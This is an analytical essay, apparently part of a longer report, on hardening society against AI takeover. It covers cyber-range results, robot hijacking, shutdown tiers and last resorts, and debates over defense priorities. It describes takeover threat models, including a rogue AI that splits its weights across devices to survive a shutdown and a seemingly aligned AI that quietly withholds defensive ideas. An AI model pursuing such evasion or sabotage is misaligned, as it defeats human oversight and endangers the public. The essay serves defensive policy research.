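The evidence from 2026 fits Buterin's short-term worry better than his long-term hope. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks, and this one imitates a company's network. The two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

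Progress was fast. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this range. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the models could act conspicuously without anyone locking them out. A real company might have noticed them. The institute's own security team noticed Mythos 5's traffic in July, though it took three days.

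The results show that today's good security practice no longer keeps the best models out of a network that nobody is monitoring. They don't settle Buterin's long-term claim, because nobody had first used a similar model to find and fix the network's flaws. At $168 a run, a government could test 10,000 company networks for about $1.7 million in model fees, though fixing the flaws it found would cost far more.

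Fixes also take time. Suppose defenders get a new model 30 days before attackers get one of similar strength, and a water company takes 90 days to install a fix. The company is then exposed for 60 days, and the same thing happens with the next model. A head start protects only organizations that can install fixes in time, which is a reason to pay for security staff at small utilities as well as better bug-finding tools.

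In a takeover, the attacker might be the newest model, which would leave defenders with no head start. If they had asked that model to find flaws, it could have reported most of them and hidden a few. Buterin concedes that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. His case for defenders therefore depends on several developers having models of roughly similar strength, or on people demanding proofs they can check without trusting the model.

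### Robots and other machines worth hijacking

Digital break-ins matter more when computers control heavy machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update could give an attacker control of millions of robots, cars and drones. An AI that hijacked them would not have to build a robot workforce, the slowest part of the engineering route, because people would already have built one.

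In one of their scenarios, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block emergency crews. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports account for a third of the country's container capacity. If robots had taken over most repair work, there might also be too few trained people to rebuild.

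Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine a highly capable AI with mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run without a connection. They recommend building safety in from the start, setting mandatory security levels, banning the most dangerous combinations and favoring specialized machines. A dishwashing robot bolted to the floor, for example, can't block a highway, whoever controls it. They admit that almost any of these limits would have an economic cost, and a country that banned general-purpose robots could fall behind one that didn't.

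Onboard computing also affects shutdown plans. If a robot is controlled from a data center, officials can stop it by cutting the connection, but a robot that runs its AI onboard would keep going until its battery ran out.

Like the RAND proposal, this hardening would also protect against attacks by people using an obedient AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if safeguards could stop a superintelligence from doing harm, even freely downloadable models would no longer threaten human survival. It is very doubtful that safeguards could achieve this, but partial success would also be useful, since most power stations will face attacks from criminals and hostile states long before they face one from a superintelligence.

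### What a shutdown has to reach

If prevention fails, people may have to cut off the infrastructure the AI runs on. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide, roughly in order of how much losing them would harm people: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. An AI might survive locally with only some of them. A single data center with its own generator could keep a copy running after the rest of the country lost power.

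The right response depends on whether an AI is resisting it. Some losses of control could be accidents in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash. None of these systems is planning anything, so cutting the links between them stops the problem. A rogue AI would adapt to whatever people did, and might wait for them to restore the links.

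Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic cutoffs installed in advance, such as the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. They should fail safe, so that a broken or hacked cutoff disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. For a hostile AI, he recommends planned escalation, in which officials take increasingly drastic steps and keep each in place until they confirm the threat is gone.

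| Severity | How far the response goes | Planned escalation against a hostile AI | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | One facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, steps that wait for a human |
| Class 1 | Data centers, networks and robots | Cutting networks, denying the AI chips, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
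| Class 2 | Power and production as well | Shutting them down despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries at once, used only in extreme cases |

Circuit breakers suit small shutdowns better than large ones because of false alarms. Suppose a cutoff checks for danger every hour and wrongly trips once in 10,000 checks. A single data center would needlessly lose service about once every 14 months, which its owner might accept, but no country would accept a nationwide blackout that often. Gruetzemacher wants Class 2 measures to require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

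Shutdown is easiest just after an AI escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period when a capable AI operates independently but hasn't yet set up backup copies, so cutting off a few known machines might be enough. Once it has spread to home computers and other devices, shutting down data centers will miss many copies. Tight control of model weights and quick detection therefore make a Class 1 response more likely to work, and may make Class 2 unnecessary.

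A shutdown may also stop the AI without getting rid of it. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a rogue AI splits its weights among many people's devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are restoring the networks, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. People could guard against this by restarting machines in a restricted diagnostic mode or by replacing the hardware. Replacing the hardware would be safer, but after months without normal service, people would be strongly tempted to switch everything back on.

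Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, and it covers only briefly how countries would coordinate. These gaps are serious because a hostile AI would try to stay hidden and could keep copies in a country that refused to cooperate.

### Food, power and the decision to act

A leader who orders a Class 2 shutdown would cut power to hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses. This could affect billions of people, and the leader might not be sure the threat was real. Gruetzemacher argues that reserves of food, medicine and backup power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because it would do less harm.

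Suppose, for example, that a takeover would do 100 units of harm, and a shutdown would reliably prevent it but do 40 units of harm itself. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. If reserves cut the harm from a shutdown to 10 units, that threshold falls to 10%. Evidence about a hidden AI would probably build up slowly, so a lower threshold could mean acting weeks earlier, while the AI had fewer copies.

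Reserves would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely, for the same reason. That may be a good trade if a shutdown is survivable and a takeover is permanent, but it is another reason to want good evidence. An AI could also fake an emergency to make a country cut its own power.

Food may be the easiest place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no country has acted on their work. He also names medicine supplies and winter gas as weak points. A country with several months of food, hospitals that can run on their own generators and a way to send orders without the internet could consider a shutdown that would be unthinkable today. It would be a separate problem to decide who has the authority to order one.

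### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to fight an AI that had already spread around the world. He considered only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own.

The most drastic shutdown option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that sends a surge through wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimeter long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut that to about 50 volts, and data centers often have similar protection, so the damage would be hard to predict.

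A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could wreck the power grid that people need to survive, while shielded robots kept working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. If officials know which data centers the AI is using, cutting their power would be much better.

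The second possibility is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer looked at three ways to do it.

| Method | How it would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | The largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so traffic can't find its way | Many of these companies are outside the US, and an AI might set up routes of its own |
| Disabling the address book | The 12 organizations that run the internet's root name servers shut them down, so names no longer lead to websites | Stored copies would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead |
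| Cutting physical links | Crews disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points, along with satellites and private cables |

The second method looks the most feasible, since nine of the 12 organizations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Yet it may also be the least effective, because names like "example.com" are mainly a convenience for people. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic and slow the AI's spread. Gruetzemacher considers partial disruption worthwhile even if a complete shutdown is impossible. But none of the three methods would delete the AI, and the people hunting for its copies would have to coordinate without the internet.

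The last option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another type would hunt down and delete the rogue AI's copies. It would have to be good at hacking and able to act independently, which could make it dangerous too. Tighter controls would make it safer but might leave it too weak to win. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

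Vermeer thought AI tools, though still speculative, looked more promising than the other two options, but he concluded that none of the three is likely to be reliable. This is strong evidence against planning to release a dangerous AI and shut it down if something goes wrong. It is weaker evidence about local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to particular data centers, which he left out because they don't have global reach. Local measures would require many countries and companies to act at almost the same time, so those countries and companies would have to agree on the plan before the emergency.

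## Do technical defenses depend on working institutions?

An air filter works even if an AI has deceived the people it protects, but only if someone has bought, installed and maintained it. Societal defenses can therefore matter even against an attack that doesn't need to deceive anyone, because they can help put technical defenses in place.

As an invented example, suppose a country has an 80% chance of completing each of four steps: funding a defense, building it properly, installing it widely and having it switched on when the attack comes. The defense then has a 41% chance of working. If a working defense cuts an AI's chance of success by the engineering route from 50% to 20%, the AI's average chance is 38%. Institutions that raised the chance of completing each step to 90% would lower that average to 30%, although they would not directly stop any pathogen or hacker.

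The institutions that put technical defenses in place often differ from those that resist persuasion. Health agencies, building inspectors, procurement offices and the security staff of small utilities do much more to get filters into schools than a constitutional court does.

### Buterin's three preconditions

Buterin's biodefense plan is a good test because it consists almost entirely of technology, which he estimates could stop even measles from spreading. Yet in *My response to AI 2027* he lists three conditions that must hold before such measures can protect more than a few hobbyists:

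- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
- The leading AI doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

Only the condition about hacking is mainly technical. Local control depends on what governments buy and whom they put in charge, and the public's willingness to defend itself depends on epistemic security.

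Buterin thinks AI could lead to either more local or more centralized control of security. Some countries have a national police command and others have many local forces, and he expects AI to make all of them rethink physical security. Governments could all come to depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or they could combine locally developed and open-source systems. A town police force that rented the same drones and software as every other force would not really be under local control.

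Suppose 20 regions run separate defenses, and an AI has an independent 10% chance of disabling each one. It has almost no chance of disabling all 20, but an 88% chance of disabling at least one. Local control is therefore much better at preventing total defeat than at keeping everyone safe. If all 20 regions bought the same software, the AI might have a 10% chance of disabling every region's defenses.

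Kokotajlo made a similar distinction in his reply. He agreed that the three conditions could prevent the AI from winning suddenly and totally, but he didn't agree that they would stop it from winning a war. For example, France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the US and China. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, answered that local control was supposed to prevent one AI from commanding such an army. Governments could use AI from different companies in different military units. But he worried that all of those AIs might be misaligned and agree to divide power among themselves.

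The public's willingness to act may be the easiest condition to undermine. Buterin imagines an AI convincing people that they don't need defenses and that anyone who builds them is a criminal. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that the AI could be subtler, making preparation look low-status and keeping people busy with culture wars. People could then stop buying filters without believing anything false about them.

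### Could an AI withhold the defenses?

Buterin objects that in AI 2027 the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install lamps, filters and sensors. Much of the July 2025 discussion under Kokotajlo's post was about whether anyone could trust the second-strongest AI.

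Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one coalition and would also develop the defensive technology. If a new sensor or vaccine threatened their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He wrote that even hundreds of competing AI companies might not solve this problem, because they would train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

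AI developers expect to rely on AI for defense. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues that "powerful, aligned AI" will be necessary to secure infrastructure and invent new protective measures. If such an AI only seemed aligned, it could do what Demski describes. Demski's objection is weaker for existing equipment that people can check themselves. For example, a technician can measure how many particles a filter traps without asking an AI.

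Kokotajlo thought the sabotage would be easy to hide, because an AI could generously fund many defensive projects but not the few that would work against it. He compared this with OpenAI. In his view, its leaders could have been lobbying for rules to prevent AI companies from concentrating power but weren't, and few people treated this as a sign of bad intentions because there was no consensus that they should lobby for such rules.

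He also worried that even if a rival company had a friendly AI, a six-month lag might be fatal, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the weaker one had missed. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that.

Tom Davidson, another co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, replied that an AI holding back good ideas might be caught. Its developer could ask it for the 50 most promising defenses while human experts separately listed 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the developer could train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson doubted that a company in a race would go to this much trouble, and he was unsure how much it would help.

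This check is less useful if an honest AI would often leave out the same ideas. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI is a saboteur, and a saboteur would omit all three of the experts' best ideas. If an honest AI would omit each idea only 20% of the time, independently, finding all three missing raises the probability of sabotage to 93%. But if people disagree so much about what is worth building that an honest AI would omit each idea 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 18%. Kokotajlo's comparison with OpenAI suggests that he expects a lot of disagreement.

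Finnveden thought that a company whose whole staff wanted strong defenses could put real pressure on its AI. Kokotajlo agreed, but had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees feared it. So even a check on an AI's technical work depends on whether people with authority are willing to suspect the AI.

Davidson also thought a six-month lag would matter less than Kokotajlo feared, because a takeover would also require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. This argument is less convincing for a pathogen than for an army of robots, because defenders may have to equip millions of buildings while the attacker equips one laboratory. Defenders could avoid this problem by installing the equipment before the race begins.

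Yudkowsky doubted that people would prepare so early, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay and was responding to the more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. If things worked that way, he asked, why had nobody already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis? He added that even after COVID-19, governments didn't shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses.

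The record after COVID-19 is a little better, since the United States built its wastewater monitoring network and eventually restricted funding for risky pathogen research. But both measures came after the disaster, which supports Yudkowsky's point about acting in advance.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Software security is a partial counterexample, because defenders got a powerful tool early. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview before it was willing to release such a capable model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks.

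Defenders have not been able to fix software flaws as quickly as they find them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By November 2, its models had found about 38,000 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12% of those reported. The share of real flaws fixed may be higher, because some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms. Even after maintainers release a fix, users remain exposed until they install it.

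People do the slow steps in fixing software flaws. Reviewers have to confirm that a flaw is real, and maintainers have to write and release a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies moved faster on their own code, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A defense therefore needs someone with the time and authority to install it, though not necessarily someone in government.

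AI could do more of the repairs, but people would then have to trust it to change critical code, so Demski's objection would apply again. Proofs that people can check independently would help for some programs. Basic precautions also allow more time for repairs because they don't depend on any particular fix. For example, a stolen password is less useful to an intruder if logging in also requires a physical key.

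### When nobody knows who is attacking

Some defenses also need a decision during the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, run by RAND, in which participants had to advise the US president during a crisis called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top-level posts, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

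The crisis began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking control of factories. Their motive was unknown.

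In the first part, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

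The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help in securing the world's networks. A rogue AI might exploit this conflict by planting evidence that implicated China. It could do so without anyone's help or trust, as long as the confusion kept the two governments from cooperating while it spread. The exercises didn't test such a deception, but they show why officials' ability to find out what is true could matter in an attack on machines.

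Participants looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense regardless of who was attacking. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures could begin while investigators were still trying to identify the attacker.

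But participants thought the US government was poorly equipped to carry out a targeted shutdown. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign. Some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, because an attacker might disable a software switch. In two of the exercises, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

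All four groups wanted the US to set up a private channel with China before any such crisis. Officials could use it to compare evidence, though each side would still have to believe the other. Practice might also help, though it can't make up for a missing shutdown switch. Girven counts 52 runs of RAND's exercises across nine scenarios, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

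The Robot Insurgency exercises are better evidence of what officials would want in a crisis than of what would work. Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario, so many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The researchers hope to repeat the exercise with ready-made plans and better tools for identifying an attacker, which would show whether preparation changes participants' decisions.

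### What keeps working after politics fails

Some defenses work without anyone making a decision during a crisis, which is the strongest argument against making everything depend on institutions. A filter traps an engineered virus whether China, terrorists or an AI released it, even while officials still disagree about the source. Formally verified code in a water plant's valve controller keeps blocking the attacks that its proof rules out, even if the government has put an AI in charge of the army.

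Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers also trip without anyone's approval, and he thinks countries could install them now without much political difficulty. Standing orders could replace some other decisions. He raises the possibility that the people who control infrastructure should shut it down by default if leaders can't reach them. This might save a country whose leaders had lost contact with its power stations. But an AI could then cause a blackout by jamming communications, so such an order would be safer for a data center than for a national grid.

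| Defense | Is a decision necessary during the crisis? | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps | No | Maintenance and, in most cases, electricity |
| Verified code | No | A correct specification, and nobody replacing the code |
| Machines without remote controls | No | Guards who keep intruders out |
| Robots whose permission to operate expires | No, they stop unless people renew it | People who refuse to renew it |
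| Circuit breakers | No, but people decide when to restart | A threshold the AI can't stay below |
| DNA order screening | Sometimes, when software flags an order | Suppliers that follow the rules |
| Sewage sequencing | Not to detect an outbreak, but to respond | Officials who act on the warning |
| Software fixes | Yes, for each newly discovered flaw | Staff who can install them in time |
| Quarantine, stockpiled masks and new vaccines | Yes | Health agencies and public cooperation |
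| Cutting off chips, networks or power | Yes | Leaders who recognize the threat and can still give orders |

Defenses that work without anyone's decision are especially valuable when an AI already has the government's trust, because officials probably wouldn't order a shutdown. They also help somewhat when an attack is too fast for officials to meet. But they can't adapt if the AI switches to another weapon, while a health agency that still functioned could at least try something new.

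Passive defenses also wear out. Filters clog, lamps burn out, and software updates can replace verified code with worse code. In AI 2027, about two and a half years pass between humans' last plausible chance to keep control and the release of the pathogens. If every building had working air-cleaning equipment at the start of that period, and 5% of the buildings still protected stopped maintaining it each month, about a fifth would be protected at the end. If 1% stopped each month, about three-quarters would be.

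An AI that controlled the government could raise that rate by cutting the maintenance budget and waiting, without having to ban filters. A government that wants its defenses to keep working even if it later stops making good decisions should therefore be willing to pay more for equipment that lasts for years and that building owners can repair without government help.

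## How do defense-in-depth advocates and skeptics set priorities?

Defense-in-depth advocates want to harden society against AI, while skeptics doubt that hardening can work. The two groups often agree about what a particular defense does but disagree about which defense to fund next. Advocates would spread money across several imperfect layers. Skeptics would put most of the effort into aligning AI or stopping anyone from building it.

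### What advocates would fund first

Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that most work on advanced AI tried to change the systems and too little tried to prepare society. Climate policy does both, and they cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Their framework divides adaptation to AI into avoidance, defense and remedy.

They suggest countering a gradual handover of decisions to AI with limits on automation in high-stakes jobs (avoidance) and with human approval, audits and whistleblower protection (defense). Their remedy is a government agency that can remove a harmful AI from its post, much as antitrust agencies overrule companies. Remedy is the weak part of the framework here, because people can't undo a takeover. Although a country can rerun a manipulated election, an agency that answers to an AI won't remove that AI, so remedies help only with early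 handovers that people can still reverse.

Two international reports in 2026 backed societal resilience without saying how much to spend on it. Bengio and colleagues treated it as one layer of defense in depth, called current efforts "uneven and largely untested", and recommended no policies. Casper and Mindermann set out research priorities that more than 100 contributors discussed in Singapore. They made resilience a fourth pillar, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The contributors agreed only that resilience should be among the priorities, and not all of them agreed on how to rank those priorities.

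In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rank resilience above nonproliferation (restricting most people's access to dangerous AI). Controls on nuclear weapons are enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous AI by only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to prepare.

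They would fund AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and reward people who report flaws. In biology, they would screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and have trusted experts use AI to try to make dangerous compounds, to expose gaps in the controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated bug-finding software. Anyone can download it, and for years it has found flaws on a scale no human could match, yet it has mostly helped defenders. This is good evidence about tools that people use, and they are writing mainly about human misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that picks its own targets.

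Buterin's defensive acceleration is broader because it also includes tools for finding the truth. But in *d/acc* he says the critique he found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive before these defenses do. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. A power company that might have to pay for the damage would have a reason to secure its controls, although a small utility might go bankrupt without having fixed anything.

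If liability isn't enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. New industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week, and at least one of the three would have no military ties. The permission would cover every such chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favored company.

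An AI that wanted to keep the chips running would have to win over all three bodies. If it had an independent 20% chance with each, its chance of succeeding in a given week would be 0.8%. If compute had been doubling every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level of about three years earlier, and a 99% cut to that of nearly seven years earlier. Chips made before the rule would keep working, so the switch would take years to become useful.

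### Where the resilience money goes

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, which Bengio and colleagues say committed $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that this sum also covers life sciences and curing diseases, but he doesn't say how it is divided. By early June 2026, the resilience program he leads was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, about half a percent of the $25 billion.

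The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The OpenAI Foundation had not included cybersecurity among the three areas it named in March. On October 1, its home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named some of the projects that would share more than $125 million from the foundation's life sciences program.

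OpenAI the company has made a separate, larger commitment to offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of critical US services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The British government is putting £100 million into a biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The smaller commitments in the table come from Bengio and colleagues.

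| Funder | Commitment | Purpose | Kind of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Mostly technical, plus alignment |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cybersecurity for critical services | Technical |
| UK government, OpenAI, Anthropic | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in credits and access | Biosecurity laboratory | Technical |
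| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects, economic opportunity | Partly societal |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Research on protecting societal systems | Mixed |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Labeling AI-made media, public education | Societal |

Most of the new money therefore goes to defenses against the engineering route, and none of the large commitments is for courts, auditors or checks on who controls a company. Counting only new money exaggerates the imbalance, because governments already pay for courts and banks already pay for identity checks. But those budgets predate concern about AI takeover, and nobody is required to spend them on preventing it.

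All of these sums are small compared with spending on AI. The companies behind Stargate, a data center project, pledged $500 billion over four years, an average of about $130 million every nine hours.

### What skeptics would do first

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around any obstacle, so they want to stop anyone from building one. In November 2025, researchers at their institute published a draft treaty meant to do this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². By common estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so the ban would rule out another training run as large as GPT-4's.

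Owners would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the training threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban, so a hidden cluster just under the limit could train very little. Because better methods would let it do more, the treaty would also ban research that makes such training more efficient.

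The treaty would work against both routes because it would prevent anyone from building an AI that could persuade people or make a pathogen. But it depends on governments agreeing, inspectors staying honest and leaders enforcing it against their own companies. The drafters admitted that the political will didn't exist. Models far beyond the limit are already running, and a ban on new training would leave them in place.

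Steven Byrnes doubted defense for different reasons. In a 2022 essay, he was pessimistic that people with a well-behaved AI could protect the world from someone else's rogue one, partly because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. He also argued that an effective defense might require drastic acts, such as breaking into foreign data centers to delete the rogue AI's copies, and that the well-behaved AI's owners would probably refuse to break the law or risk a war.

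The decision chokepoints that keep an AI from seizing power would also delay an AI that was defending people, because it would have to ask permission before acting. This is awkward for advocates. Governments could reduce the delay by approving a few limited responses in advance, such as isolating an infected network, but they could hardly give advance approval for an attack on another country's computers.

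Kokotajlo's top priority would be aligning the most powerful AIs, and he thinks the world might survive some weaker misaligned ones. He also wants countries to govern AI development together, roughly as the UN Security Council governs some questions of war. He believes attackers generally have the advantage, but thinks joint governance could work anyway. One commenter replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and two of them are the countries racing to build AI.

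Another objection is that hardening without nonproliferation never ends. If anyone can get a powerful AI, defenders have to keep blocking every new weapon that any such AI might invent. Suppose a new kind of weapon appears every year and defenders have a 95% chance of being ready for each. Their chance of being ready every time is about 60% over ten years and 21% over thirty.

The same arithmetic applies to a ban, which also has to hold every year. If a ban has a 5% chance of failing each year and failure means disaster, the chance of avoiding that disaster for thirty years is also 21%. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat nonproliferation, and that the results would be worse if nobody had prepared.

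Combining a ban with hardening helps a great deal. If defenses have a 95% chance of holding in each year after the ban collapses, the chance of getting through thirty years is 54%, even if nobody can restore the ban. If governments could restore it within a year each time, the chance would be 93%. The objection is a good reason not to rely on hardening alone, but not to abandon it.

### What they disagree about

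Advocates and skeptics of defense-in-depth don't split cleanly by which takeover route they consider likely. Kokotajlo is skeptical of hardening, even though his best-known scenario begins with an AI winning people's trust. Kapoor and Narayanan favor hardening but would mostly fund technical defenses. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could bypass people, but they would also expect a superintelligence to be very persuasive.

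The two sides disagree more clearly about how capable the attacker is. Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind criminals and hostile states with AI tools, whom a hospital can keep out by fixing its software, while Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of an opponent that has read the hospital's security plan and understands it better than the staff do. Each side can be right about the attacker it describes. A government has to prepare for both kinds of attacker, and will probably face the weaker one first.

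Priorities also depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Kokotajlo agrees that a slower arrival would leave more room for defensive technology. An advocate who expects superintelligence within a few years therefore has good reason to support slowing it down, as Buterin does with his emergency switch.

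People also disagree about whether one leading AI is safer than several. Suppose five companies each have an independent 50% chance of aligning their AI. There is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds and a 3% chance that all five do. Several companies are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everyone, but much more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can destroy everyone. Tom Davidson, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thought that Buterin's optimism about defense was a reason to oppose merging all the projects into one.

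Several misaligned AIs might not cooperate with each other. Another commenter suggested that one of them could help humans defeat two rivals in exchange for 80% of all future resources, which is more than it would get from a three-way split. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it. The objection seems right for an AI far beyond human ability, but less certain for one that still needed human help to win.

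### A ranking for each set of beliefs

The table ranks nine measures by how much they deserve the next share of money and political effort, with 1 as the top priority. The rankings are judgments, since nobody has tested the measures' effects. A "limited AI" is one that people could still stop if they noticed it in time.

| Measure | Social route, limited AI | Engineering route, limited AI | Social route, super-intelligence | Engineering route, super-intelligence | If only months remain | Who supports it |
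|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting more advanced training | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | Up | Mainly skeptics |
| Alignment | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Same | Both camps |
| Compute controls and security for model weights | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Up | Both camps, in different forms |
| Secure software and protected infrastructure | 7 | 2 | 7 | 4 | Down | Both camps |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 | Down | Both camps |
| Decision chokepoints | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Up | Mainly advocates |
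| Institutions | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | Down | Mainly advocates |
| Epistemic security | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 | Down | Mainly advocates |
| Financial identity checks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | Same | Few people in either camp discuss them |

Halting AI development ranks low against a limited AI because it would cost a lot and cheaper defenses might be enough. Compute controls rank high against a superintelligence mainly because nobody could enforce a halt without knowing where the chips are. With only months left, a company could still add an approval rule or tighten security around its model weights, but a country wouldn't have time to refit its buildings or reform its courts.

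Priorities also depend on the number of leading AIs. If there is only one, alignment and limits on the company that owns it become higher priorities, because no rival system could help people resist. Secure software and biosecurity become higher priorities when several AIs are of similar strength, because defenders could use other AIs to build and check these defenses.

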